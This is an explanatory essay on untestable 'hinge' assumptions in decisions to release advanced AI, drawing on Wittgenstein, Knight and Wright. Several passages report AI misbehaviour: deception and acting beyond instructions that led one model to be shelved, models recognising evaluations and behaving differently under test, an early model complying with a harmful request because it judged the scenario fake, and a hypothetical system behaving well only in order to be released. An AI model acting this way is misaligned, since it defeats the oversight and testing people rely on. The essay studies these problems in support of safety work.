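# Hinge assumptions in decisions about advanced AI: what they are, why some cannot be tested first, and how to choose among them

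## What does it mean for a decision about AI to rest on an assumption nobody can check first?

Some decisions about advanced artificial intelligence depend on a claim that nobody can verify before the decision has to be made. For example, a developer might have trained a powerful AI system and now have to decide whether to release it. The system has behaved well in every test, but a failure in those tests would have done little harm, because the developer could have stopped the run, read the logs and trained the system again. After release, the system will also act in situations where nobody could undo a failure. Whether release is the right choice depends on whether the good behaviour carries over to those situations. The transfer assumption is the claim that it does. It is part of the wider problem of alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour accord with what people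 want or value.

Worley's *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2019, first posted in 2018) introduced the phrase "epistemically necessary hinge propositions" for assumptions that reasoning about alignment cannot do without. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The paper takes the word "hinge" from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein and argues for choosing whichever such assumption carries the least risk of false confidence in safety.

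Developers faced versions of the release decision several times in 2026. In April Anthropic decided not to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available, citing the large jump in the model's capabilities. In September OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

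Astra was in one respect the easier case, because the tests found something bad and OpenAI acted on it. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether its developers will hold it back "when something looks wrong". The transfer assumption matters most when nothing looks wrong. In its risk report on Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic said it did not believe that the model had "dangerous coherent goals". The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, credits Anthropic with being careful in many places to say that it had observed aligned behaviour, not that the model itself was aligned. Judging the model's goals from that behaviour requires something like the transfer assumption.

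### The release decision as a table

Decision theorists lay out a choice like this as a table. The rows are acts, the things the developer can do. The columns are states, the possible conditions of the world that the developer does not control. Each cell holds a payoff, a number for how good or bad the outcome of that act would be in that state.

| | Transfer assumption true | Transfer assumption false |
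|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −10,000 |
| Hold back | 40 | 0 |

The units are arbitrary and nobody measured these numbers. "Hold back" here means keeping the system out of every situation where nobody could undo a failure, which is stricter than keeping it from the public. Anthropic's own staff used Mythos Preview heavily for coding while the public had no access to it, and the risk report concerns the danger that a model used inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. A developer that holds back can still use the system where failures can be undone, and may release it later, so holding back a system that would have behaved well yields 40 rather than 0. If the assumption is false, holding back yields 0, because the developer gains nothing and no disaster follows.

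Release is better in the left-hand column, 100 to 40, but holding back is better in the right-hand column, 0 to −10,000. Neither act is better in both columns, which is what it means for the decision to rest on the assumption. If releasing an untrustworthy system still had a value of 20, release would be better in both columns, and the developer could decide without knowing whether the system was trustworthy.

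The developer can make two kinds of error. A false positive is judging a system or safety method sound when it is not. Here, that means trusting the system and releasing it, with an outcome of −10,000. A false negative is judging a system or method unsound when it would have worked, which here means holding back a system that deserved trust. These definitions follow Worley, for whom the positive finding is that an alignment scheme will work, so a false positive is the more dangerous error. In cancer screening the reverse is true. A "positive" result there means that the test found signs of disease, so a false positive leads to a fright and further tests, while a false negative can be fatal. Other work on AI safety often keeps the medical sense, so for a program that screens for harmful requests, a false positive is a harmless request that the program flags.

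Each error is measured against the best the developer could have done in the same column. The false positive loses 10,000 units (−10,000 where 0 was possible) and the false negative loses 60 (40 where 100 was possible). This is a case of asymmetric cost, in which one of two possible errors does far more harm than the other. Worley draws the same contrast for alignment research. Someone who wrongly rejects a workable alignment scheme delays the benefits of safe AGI, a comparatively small loss, while someone who wrongly trusts an unworkable scheme causes an "astronomically large" one. Worley assumes that the outcomes of AGI cluster around total success and catastrophe, with little in between, and the two columns reflect that assumption. Anyone who expects mostly moderate failures, damaging but recoverable, would want a third column with a milder number.

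Losing sixty units still matters. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had accepted "costly delays" to both commercial release and internal use. Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model (the first long stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei's essay calls this a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The 0 in the table rests on the assumption that waiting does not itself end in catastrophe, but some people think it can.

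### Risk and deep uncertainty

The table does not give the probability of each column. A developer that knew those probabilities could weight the payoffs by them, much as an insurer does. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty. He used "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as in much of insurance. He called everything else "uncertainty". He thought it usually arises because a situation is "in a high degree unique", so nobody can group it with similar ones.

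A developer can run one test ten thousand times and count how often the system misbehaves. Those runs form a group in Knight's sense, so the count gives a frequency, but only for test runs. The developer needs a frequency for systems this capable acting where failure is permanent, and no record of such cases exists. Records of earlier, weaker systems in settings where failures were easier to recover from help somewhat, but how much they help is part of the transfer assumption.

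Knight then conceded that the difference between risk and uncertainty does not affect how someone acts when deciding a single case, a point that people who cite him tend to leave out. Such a person, he wrote, turns an opinion into odds, so many successes in so many trials, and treats those odds like any others. He also doubted that an intelligent person would treat a case involving objective probabilities as wholly isolated, since similar cases recur over a lifetime. The one exception he allowed was a decision with a person's whole fortune or life at stake. The −10,000 cell looks much like that exception, because a developer that lands there has no later rounds in which to recover the loss.

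In *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), the economist John Maynard Keynes ranked examples by how uncertain they are. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. The prospect of a European war and the price of copper twenty years ahead are fully uncertain, because there is no scientific basis for calculating any probability and "We simply do not know." Keynes added that people must act anyway, so they behave as if they had properly added up the advantages and disadvantages, each multiplied by its probability. An AI developer is in the same position and cannot avoid deciding, because holding back is also a choice with its own payoffs.

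Later writers on public policy widened the idea and called it deep uncertainty. Most of them use the definition in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a study for the American research organisation RAND. Deep uncertainty is a situation in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value them. A situation can therefore be deeply uncertain even when the probabilities are known and agreed.

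The release decision has trouble in all of those places. No agreed theory connects the way developers train a system with the way it will act in circumstances unlike its training, so there is little basis for a probability. And two people who agreed on every fact might still put different numbers in the −10,000 cell, because they disagree about how much weight the interests of future generations deserve. Lempert and colleagues' vocabulary helps to place the transfer assumption. Their "policy levers" correspond to acts and their "measures" to the standards behind the payoffs. A state of the world combines "exogenous uncertainties", which are factors outside the decision-maker's control, with "relationships", which are the ways levers and outside factors together produce the future. The transfer assumption is mainly a claim about the relationship between conduct under test and conduct elsewhere.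 More data about outside conditions, such as who will use the system and for what, would not settle it.

Authors use different names for deep uncertainty. Andreoletti, Chiffi and Taebi (2022), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, prefer "severe uncertainty" and list "fundamental" (the word in Worley's title), "radical", "deep", "great" and "genuine" as alternatives. They extend the definition to cases where people are unsure which theory of rational choice to apply, and they admit that the line between risk and uncertainty is not always sharp, which seems right. A developer can write "1 in 1,000" above the right-hand column of the table, but under deep uncertainty another well-informed person can write "1 in 5", and neither has evidence that would require the other to change their estimate. People can still know something useful under deep uncertainty, since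 good test results rule out a system that misbehaves everywhere.

### Untested, untestable in time, and untestable by anyone

"Nobody knows whether this is safe" can describe quite different situations, and a developer's next step should depend on which one it is in.

Often an assumption is unchecked only because nobody has made the effort to test it. Johnson reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models in 2026 until it could improve its misuse classifiers, programs that detect attempts to put a model to harmful use. The company had found that the classifiers fell short of the standard it wanted for more capable models. A team can test whether a classifier catches a given sort of harmful request by sending it many such requests. Until the team does so, the assumption that the classifier works is unchecked, but a developer that described the question as deeply uncertain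 would be making an excuse.

With the transfer assumption, decisive evidence against it may well arrive too late. If a released system fails where nobody can undo the failure, everyone learns that the assumption was false, but only after the decision that depended on it. The same is true of Keynes's examples, such as the prospect of a European war. Nobody could calculate the chance of one in February 1937, and by the end of September 1939 it had begun. Whether an assumption can be tested in time depends on the deadline, so a developer that postpones the deadline may be able to test more. Extra weeks allow more experiments and a closer look at a model's internal workings. They help much less when the only test that would settle the matter is the irreversible situation itself.

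Other assumptions would stay unchecked however long anyone waited. One of Worley's two main examples is whether moral facts exist, meaning whether some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. People's values conflict, so a system that acts on them needs a way to resolve the conflicts, and Worley argues that the choice of method depends on a view about moral facts. But nobody can reliably assess how likely any such view is to be true. Worley traces this to an old problem called epistemic circularity, which is that knowing anything reliably requires already knowing something reliably, such as that a particular method of inquiry can be trusted. An experiment cannot solve the problem, because whoever ran it would already be trusting instruments, memory and senses. Andreoletti and colleagues use the word "trans-scientific" for uncertainty over questions that science cannot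 always answer. How large the loss in the −10,000 cell should be is partly such a question, because it depends on what people ought to care about as well as on what would happen.

Some assumptions that can't be tested now might be testable later, and it isn't always obvious which ones. Worley's other example is whether an advanced AI would have a mind. Worley argues that designers have to assume an answer today because some alignment methods would work only on a system with a mind. But Worley grants that the uncertainty "may not be fundamental", since a successful theory of consciousness might one day resolve it. A developer who must decide this month has to proceed without the answer either way. If the developer can wait, research might eventually settle the question about minds, though on Worley's account no amount of research would settle the question about moral facts.

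## What is a hinge proposition?

Worley took the word "hinge" from notes that Wittgenstein wrote in the last eighteen months of his life, published as *On Certainty* (Wittgenstein, 1969). In them, Wittgenstein was answering G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher who claimed to know for certain that "here is one hand" and that the earth had existed long before his birth. Wittgenstein did not doubt these things either, but he thought "know" was the wrong word for them. Someone who knows a thing can usually say how they know it, and Moore could offer no ground for "here is one hand" that was more certain than the claim itself.

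Wittgenstein gives his alternative in section 341, where he writes that people can raise questions and doubts only because they leave certain propositions undoubted. These propositions are "as it were like hinges" on which the questions and doubts turn. His examples include having two hands, one's own name and never having been on the moon. These are ordinary facts, but giving them up would mean giving up many other beliefs. Wittgenstein might be sure of the date of a battle, yet if a respected history book gave another date, he would change his mind and go on trusting his judgement. But if he doubted that he had two hands, he could not settle the matter by looking, because he would have no better reason to trust his eyes than to trust that he had hands.

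Wittgenstein argues that any checking has to leave something else undoubted. In section 343 he writes, "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." He rejects the explanation that people settle for some assumptions because life is too short to investigate everything. If that were the reason, a researcher with unlimited time could go back and check the hinges one by one. But even someone doing an experiment, who may have plenty of doubts, does not doubt that the apparatus in front of them exists. A chess player cannot plan a checkmate while wondering whether the pieces change places by themselves. A person may do a multiplication twice to be safe, or ask a friend to go over it, but Wittgenstein doubts that the answer would be any more certain after twenty checks.

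Wittgenstein did not use the word "assumption" consistently. Elsewhere in the notes he says that someone calculating the dimensions of a bridge must begin somewhere with an assumption or a decision. The notes are first drafts that he did not live to revise. Elizabeth Anscombe, one of his editors, chose what went into the book, and she left out remarks about knowing other people's minds because they did not fit the treatise on certainty she saw in the notes. P. M. S. Hacker's new edition, Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* (2025), restores them. But two other sections support section 343. In section 337 Wittgenstein denies that an experimenter takes "certain presuppositions on trust", and in section 110 he says that giving grounds comes to an end in "an ungrounded way of acting", not in an ungrounded presupposition.

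In the broad sense that Worley needs, a hinge proposition is one that an inquiry must take for granted in order to proceed, and so cannot itself establish. Taking it for granted does not make it true. Wittgenstein wrote that the truth of certain empirical propositions belongs to our frame of reference. In *Hinge propositions and the serenity prayer* (2004), the philosopher Crispin Wright comments that Wittgenstein had better mean our acceptance of them as true. The history of moon travel supports Wright. Around 1950, Wittgenstein could treat it as certain that nobody had ever been to the moon, because physics as he knew it ruled out the trip. Astronauts landed there in July 1969.

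### Why every inquiry takes something for granted

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived an ancient puzzle called the problem of the criterion. To sort true beliefs from false ones, a person needs a reliable method. But to find out whether a method is reliable, they have to check whether it gives the right answers, which requires already knowing some of them. Chisholm saw three possible responses. A person can start from particular things they believe they know and judge methods by them, start from a method and judge particular beliefs by it, or become a sceptic. He chose the first, and admitted that it begs the question.

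Worley applies the term epistemic circularity to the problem as a whole, but William Alston, another American philosopher, used it more narrowly, for supporting the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that same source. Suppose a woman defends her eyesight by its record. On Monday she seemed to see a cup on the table, and there was a cup; on Tuesday she seemed to see a dog, and there was a dog. If she confirmed every entry by looking, only someone who already trusts her eyesight can use the record. Her argument differs from an ordinary circular argument because "my eyesight is reliable" is not one of its premises. But a fortune-teller could produce an equally perfect record for a crystal ball by checking each of its answers against the ball itself.

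The same difficulty limits any measurement. In the first part of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004), Wright considers his evidence that his desk is about 1.75 metres long. That evidence can be no stronger than his independent grounds for thinking that the tape was accurate and that he read it carefully. He can check the tape against another tape, so the limit does little harm here. But if he wants to know whether he is dreaming, he needs grounds for thinking that he did not merely dream he carried out whatever procedure he used to find out.

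Wittgenstein's hinges are one response to this, though they do not supply the missing justification. He says that the demand for it comes to an end, and that people then simply act, as they do when they get up from a chair without first checking that they have two feet.

### Wright's three-step pattern

Wright, in *On Epistemic Entitlement (II)*, calls Wittgenstein's examples "a mixed bag" and picks out one kind that he can describe exactly. Each case of this kind has some evidence, a conclusion it supports, and a background condition. In one of Wright's cases, someone looks at animals in a zoo, and in another, someone looks at a wall. The last column of this table applies his scheme to an AI safety test, which he does not discuss.

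| | Zebras | Red wall | AI safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The animals look like zebras | The wall looks red | The system behaved well in every test |
| Conclusion | They are zebras | The wall is red | The system will behave well where nobody could undo a failure |
| Background condition | They are not cleverly disguised mules | It is not a white wall bathed in red light | Behaviour in tests carries over to such situations |

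A visitor who seriously suspects that the zoo has disguised mules as zebras cannot conclude from an animal's stripes that it is a zebra. Likewise, a developer who doubts the transfer assumption cannot conclude from good test results that the system will behave well after release. In another of Wright's cases, a stranger tells you something, and the background condition is that the stranger is truthful. Someone who doubts the stranger's honesty need not think the statement is false, since liars sometimes say true things. Similarly, a system might behave well after release even if its conduct in tests was no guide to its conduct elsewhere, but a developer who doubts the transfer assumption cannot use the test results as a reason to expect good behavior.

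Wright uses the term "cognitive project" for a question together with a procedure for answering it. Looking outside to find out today's weather and reading the forecast in yesterday's newspaper are two projects with the same question. The first depends on working eyesight and the second on a reliable forecaster. An authenticity-condition of a project is a condition such that anyone who doubts it can no longer rely on the method's results, whatever they are. Wright earlier called this a "presupposition", but he dropped the word because philosophers disagree about whether people presuppose such things when they look out of a window.

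Because of the words "whatever they are", only the general form of the transfer assumption strictly meets Wright's definition. If conduct in tests were no guide at all to conduct elsewhere, bad results would mean as little as good ones. But a developer's worry is usually one-sided: the system may behave well only where it can do little harm. That worry discredits good results but not bad ones, which is why OpenAI could sensibly act on the deception it found in GPT-6.1 Astra without first settling whether tests are a good guide in general. The distinction matters little, since Wright's own example of disguised mules is one-sided in the same way. A visitor who suspects a disguise has no reason to doubt that an animal that looks like a mule is one.

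A cornerstone is a proposition on which a whole region of thought depends. Without warrant for it, people could not rationally claim warrant for any belief in that region. "Warrant" here means whatever makes it rational to accept a proposition. Generalising from samples depends on the cornerstone that nature is fairly uniform, and everything people believe on the strength of their senses depends on the cornerstone that there is a material world. Sceptics exploit a circularity in the case for a material world. The only obvious evidence for it comes from particular observations, such as seeing one's hand, and those observations count as evidence only if there is a material world.

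The transfer assumption is a cornerstone for a much smaller set of beliefs, those about irreversible situations that rest on test results alone. It is easier to check than the existence of a material world, but harder to check than the zoo's honesty. A visitor worried about disguised mules can ask to examine one, and someone worried about red light can change the bulb, so an assumption made in one project can be investigated in another. But the obvious way to check the transfer assumption further is to go ahead with the release itself.

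Wright admits that his scheme does not cover all of Wittgenstein's cases. One exception is "I have never been on the moon", which is not a background condition of any particular method. If a man in 1950 discovered that he had been there, he would have to ask how he could have forgotten the journey and how everyone could have kept it secret. The discovery would give him reason to doubt much of what he had ever believed, but it would not identify any one procedure that had failed.

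### How much warrant does the background condition need?

Philosophers disagree about whether the visitor needs some reason to think the animals are not disguised mules before concluding that they are zebras. Conservatives say the visitor does, because evidence supports a conclusion only for someone who already has warrant for the background condition. Liberals say it is enough to have no reason to doubt the condition. (The labels are not political, and liberals about perception are also called dogmatists.) If Smith looks at his watch and says it is eight o'clock, a liberal can hold that you now know the time, provided Smith knows it and you have no reason to think he is lying. A conservative says you also need independent grounds for trusting Smith.

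Hardly anyone could be liberal about everything, which Wright says would license "an open flood of epistemic irresponsibility", and being conservative about everything would set a standard that nobody could meet. The liberal view is strong for ordinary perception. A small child who sees a dog surely has good reason to believe that there is a dog, though the child has never considered trick lighting or disguises. When someone makes a claim, however, conservatives have a strong case. If you say that there is a blue jay on the bird feeder and someone asks whether you can tell a blue jay from a robin, you can't just reply "I have no view about that". You have to answer "of course" or qualify what you said. Wright concludes that a person may have warrant on the liberal's terms, but that claiming to have it commits them to saying that the background conditions hold.

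A developer that tells the public or a regulator that its system is safe to release is making a claim, so the conservative standard fits even if liberals are right about children and dogs. Liberalism would not help the developer much anyway, because it excuses people from supporting a background condition only while they have no reason to doubt it, and a developer that has read about Astra's deceptive behaviour has some reason. Wright adds that on a conservative view the amount of independent evidence needed may vary with the interests of the people involved. Someone deciding about an irreversible release would then need more evidence than someone looking at zebras.

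Liberalism also seems to make some knowledge too easy to get. Moore argued from the existence of his hands to the existence of an external world, and on the liberal view a person might get their first warrant for believing in an external world that way. A developer could likewise reason that the system passed its tests, so it will behave well after release, and so tests are a good guide to its behaviour. McBride (2017), in *Reflections on Moore's 'Proof'*, sets out a liberal reply from Martin Davies. Someone trying to settle whether there is an external world starts by treating the question as open, and while it is open they cannot rationally take a visual experience to show that there is a hand. Similarly, a developer who is really asking whether tests are a good guide cannot rationally use test results to answer that question while it is open.

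Wright thinks Moore's argument from hands to an external world fails because it is circular in the way Alston describes. Experience can give someone warrant for "I have hands" only if they already have warrant for an external world. McBride argues that Wright does not escape the problem so easily, and may be worse placed than the liberal to explain what is wrong with the argument. If every attempt to gather evidence for an external world is circular, Wright must explain where the prior warrant comes from. His answer is entitlement, a rational warrant that does not consist in evidence. Philosophers disagree about whether there can be such a warrant.

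### Can people choose or revise their hinges?

Interpreters of Wittgenstein disagree about what sort of thing a hinge is, and therefore about whether anyone can choose one or give one up. In *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty*, Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard survey the main positions and each defend their own.

Danièle Moyal-Sharrock thinks that hinges are ways of acting, not propositions. A patient who shows a doctor an aching hand does not first say that it is a hand, and the doctor would be puzzled to hear it. Both act on it without a thought. When philosophers put the certainty into words, they are stating something like a rule, which is neither true nor false. So nobody adopts a hinge the way a scientist adopts a hypothesis, and no evidence refutes one. Moyal-Sharrock counts about 300 examples in Wittgenstein's notes and sorts them into linguistic, personal, local and universal hinges.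 Communities can lose some of them. "No one was ever on the moon" was local, part of the outlook of certain people at a certain time, and it lapsed as an obsolete rule does. The comparison is a little strained, because this rule became obsolete as a result of people going to the moon. Nobody can give up universal hinges, such as that people do not live again after losing their heads.

Duncan Pritchard accepts that hinges are propositions but thinks people hold them with an unusual kind of commitment, a gut certainty that reasons did not produce and do not support. He thinks one general commitment underlies all the particular hinges. This "über hinge" is that one's picture of the world is broadly right. Certainty that one has hands expresses it because a mistake about that would throw the whole picture into doubt. On his reading, nobody chooses such a commitment, but particular hinges do change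 with circumstances. Someone who wakes up in hospital after an explosion can sensibly wonder whether they still have hands, and check. Wittgenstein illustrated such changes by comparing some propositions to a riverbed and others to the water flowing over it. Over time, hard propositions may become fluid and fluid ones may harden.

P. F. Strawson, the first major philosopher to write at length on *On Certainty*, likened Wittgenstein to David Hume. On his reading, people naturally believe in physical objects and in learning from experience and could not stop if they tried, so they cannot choose or revise these basic beliefs. He thought arguing with the sceptic was as pointless as the sceptic's doubt.

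Annalisa Coliva counts fewer propositions as hinges than Wittgenstein does. Her list includes "there is an external world" but not "I have hands". She compares hinges to the rules of a game, which are part of the game but not moves in it. In her view, accepting them is part of being rational about evidence. That seems to leave little room for choice, since a person who dropped one would have stopped weighing evidence altogether.

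Michael Williams allows the most freedom in choosing hinges. He calls them "methodological necessities" and ties them to particular inquiries. Historians must accept that the earth existed in the past and that old documents are not all worthless, or they are not doing history. Different inquiries have different hinges, so people choose their hinges indirectly when they choose what to investigate. Pritchard objects that the metaphor has misled Williams. A carpenter can move the hinges of a door, but Wittgenstein's point was only that something has to stay still. Pritchard's reading fits the text better here, since in section 317 Wittgenstein denies that we chose this game. Pritchard also thinks that Williams concedes too much to the sceptic, who could adopt hinges under which nobody knows anything about the world.

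Wright is closer to Williams than to Strawson. He describes the attitude to a hinge as trust, and thinks people may keep trusting it only while they have no specific evidence against it, so his hinges are open to revision. Pritchard replies that one can trust something while being agnostic about whether it is true, which is nothing like our certainty that we have hands. Penelope Maddy rejects the premise of the debate, arguing in *Wittgenstein on Hinges* that Wittgenstein was not a hinge epistemologist.

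### Is the transfer assumption a hinge?

The assumption that a model will behave after release as it did in tests functions as a hinge proposition within a testing programme. People cannot doubt this assumption while they treat test results as evidence for release. More tests of the same kind would not settle the doubt, just as checking a multiplication for the twentieth time adds nothing. To that extent, section 343 of *On Certainty* applies, because having more time to run tests would not solve the problem.

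Outside the programme, the transfer assumption no longer resembles Wittgenstein's examples. He said that if Moore denied the things he claimed to know, people would think him demented. Nobody thinks that about an engineer who doubts the transfer assumption. The engineer can still trust the logs, the arithmetic and the laws of physics, and loses only the step from test results to release. Developers also lack the gut certainty that Pritchard describes, since they argue about the assumption, put rough odds on it and sometimes act against it by holding a system back. The assumption is also a hypothesis about how certain machines behave, which events could show to be false. Wittgenstein wrote in section 402 that his own examples do not serve as foundations in the way that hypotheses do, since people replace a hypothesis when it turns out false. For the developer's position as a whole, the transfer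 assumption also fits the description he rejected in section 343, as something people settle for because they must decide before they know the answer.

So the transfer assumption is an authenticity-condition for one kind of test, and a hinge in roughly Williams's sense, but it is not one of Wittgenstein's. Worley's advice about which hinge to choose depends on that difference, because it makes sense only for assumptions that people can doubt. Nobody could follow it if hinges were what Strawson, Pritchard or Moyal-Sharrock take them to be. Worley's other examples can also be doubted, since philosophers have long questioned whether moral facts exist and whether a machine could have a mind. But assumptions that people can doubt lack the security of Wittgenstein's hinges. Those must stay put because nobody can do without a picture of the world, whereas a developer can do without the transfer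 assumption by declining to treat test results as a reason for release.

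## Why can some assumptions about advanced AI not be tested before acting?

A developer that doubts the transfer assumption will want a test whose results would hold after release. At least five obstacles make such tests hard to build for advanced AI. Money and ingenuity can reduce some of these obstacles, but others would remain however good the testing became. A developer needs to know which kind it faces before deciding whether to keep testing.

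### The test presupposes the answer

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise when it is being tested. A model with this ability could behave well in tests and badly elsewhere. More tests of the same kind would not expose the difference, because every new result would depend on the same assumption that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere.

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave nine leading language models 1,000 transcripts of AI systems at work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which came from tests. They scored the answers with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting would score 1. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts in which the AI system acted as an agent, working through a task in many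 steps.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *EvalDetectBench* with newer models and a more careful method. Questions that worked well on one model could produce near-chance results on another, so they picked up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20. Every model they tried as a judge also judged transcripts from Claude models to be more like real use, which could distort the rankings. They then tried 12 models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

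These scores measure what a model can do when someone asks it outright. Nobody asks during an ordinary test, so Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper bound. They also have to assume that the models answer honestly. A model might recognise a test without changing its behaviour.

The easiest evidence that models recognise tests unprompted is what they write while reasoning. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by the evaluation group Apollo Research that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. During the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80%. In October 2025 Anthropic declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios, including ones meant to elicit blackmail and attempted murder. Anthropic said that the model had often remarked on the test, and that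 the company did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator later declined to issue any alignment assessment of a leading model for the same reason.

A model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. Heidari and colleagues studied six openly available models using a probe, a simple measurement on the activations, or numbers, that a model computes as it processes text. They built the probe from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. At its best layer in each model, the probe separated real users' messages from questions in an honesty test with an AUROC above 0.7. The models then answered 1,000 of the honesty questions three times each. A judge model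 found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the probe's reading hardly predicted which answers would mention being tested (the correlation stayed below 0.19). The probe may also have picked up other differences between real messages and honesty questions. Still, a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it has not recognised one.

Anthropic found the same gap in Claude Mythos Preview, using a tool that turns activations into short English descriptions. In automated audits, another AI model played out scenarios designed to draw out misconduct. Mythos Preview showed awareness of being evaluated in about 7.6% of its turns, mostly without saying so, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In real coding work inside the company, it showed such awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns, or roughly 0.3%.

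To see whether this awareness affected behaviour, Anthropic dampened the activation patterns associated with recognising a test in an early version of the model, and reran the audits. The model behaved moderately worse, cooperating more with users' attempts at misuse, while deception rose only slightly. Even then it misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without any dampening. Dampening unrelated patterns had smaller effects, or effects the company could not distinguish from chance. So recognising tests seems to have made that model's results look somewhat better than they should have.

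Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the report published with the model, describes cases in which an early version internally represented a scenario as fake and as a test of whether it would refuse, then complied anyway. A model that acts carelessly whenever it concludes that a situation is fake will do real damage if it is ever wrong, even though a developer could read the compliance as harmless because the model thought nothing was at stake.

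Developers can make tests harder to recognise. For the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic compared real coding sessions with three kinds of audit scenario. Some were entirely invented, with another model simulating every message and result. Others were invented but ran in a real coding environment, and the rest were built from real sessions. The entirely invented scenarios were the easiest to tell from real use, both with probes and by asking the model afterwards how real each transcript seemed. Using probes, Anthropic could not distinguish between real sessions and the scenarios built from them. The model's ratings did distinguish between these, but not between real sessions and invented scenarios run in a real coding environment. Anthropic concluded that building scenarios from real transcripts improves realism, but warned that some high-stakes situations may have no real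 transcripts to build from.

For everyday conduct, this obstacle is a matter of degree, but it is much harder to overcome for the situations that the transfer assumption is about. Nobody has records of a new model in a position where people could not undo its failure, so testers have to invent the scenario, and models are best at recognising invented scenarios. More realistic tests also do not remove a regress. To confirm that a model has not recognised a test, a developer has to use a probe or a question and trust that it would have revealed the recognition.

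### The same behaviour fits different goals

Even a test that no system could recognise would show a developer only the system's behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone cannot establish what a system's goals are. The paper is about AI systems that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the result applies equally to people watching AI systems.

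The setup has three parts. A policy, π, describes what an agent would do in every situation. A reward function, R, gives a number for how much the agent values each thing that could happen. A planner, p, is whatever turns those values into actions, including the agent's mistakes and biases, so that p(R) = π. An observer sees at most π and wants to work out R.

Suppose an AI system can report or hide the flaws it finds in its own code, and it reports every one.

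| Value of reporting | Value of hiding | How the system chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the option it values most | Reports |
| 0 | 1 | Takes the option it values least | Reports |
| 0 | 0 | Reports out of fixed habit | Reports |

The system in the top row wants people to know about flaws and acts on that competently. The one below it wants them not to know, but it gets every decision wrong by its own standards and so behaves the same way. The second case seems perverse, but only an assumption about how rational the system is can rule it out.

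The example generalises to any planner p and reward function R that together produce π. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so an agent with the opposite values acts in exactly the same way. In fact, every possible reward function fits π, because some planner ignores the reward function and always outputs π, like the habit in the bottom row.

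Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve this problem, as Armstrong and Mindermann show. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner p and reward function R. Changing p and R to −p and −R adds little more than a couple of minus signs, so the opposite explanation is almost exactly as simple. Some silly explanations, such as a perfectly rational agent whose only value is doing whatever it in fact does, are about as simple as any explanation could be. A true account of a person's preferences and biases would probably take a longer program.

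Even a complete record of the agent's behaviour in every possible situation would not settle what it values. But a modest assumption can narrow the possibilities considerably. For example, onlookers assume that someone who loses at chess was trying to win, and they are nearly always right. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions and argue that nobody can derive them from the observations alone.

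The theorem would also not be a problem for a developer that knew a system's complete policy. The developer would know how the system behaves after release, and could decide whether to release it without knowing why it behaves that way. But tests reveal only part of the policy, and people use a guess about the system's goals to fill in the rest. Here a more ordinary rival explanation matters more than the perverse one. A system might value being released, and report flaws during testing because that is how to get released. Such a system is perfectly rational, so assuming rationality does not rule it out, and it behaves just like the system in the top row until the tests are over.

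Reading a model's internal activations can give evidence that its behaviour does not. In one audit described in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1, the model talked for many simulated months with a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, declining to make major life decisions for the user and repeatedly pointing them towards a therapist and people in their life. Nobody mentioned grading, but a tool for reading the model's activations described one point in the exchange as a "reward-model scoring example". In an audit of Mythos Preview, the model refused to help buy weapons-grade uranium, citing the danger of nuclear proliferation, while a similar tool described the exchange as a safety evaluation.

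These readings make it more plausible that the models were behaving well for the sake of a score, but they do not prove it. A nurse who knows that an inspector is watching may act kindly to impress the inspector or out of real kindness. To decide between explanations like these, researchers have to assume which internal patterns count as a goal and which are only information the model has. They can check the consequences of that assumption by changing the patterns and seeing what happens. Once they accept some assumptions of this kind, the obstacle to testing becomes a matter of degree.

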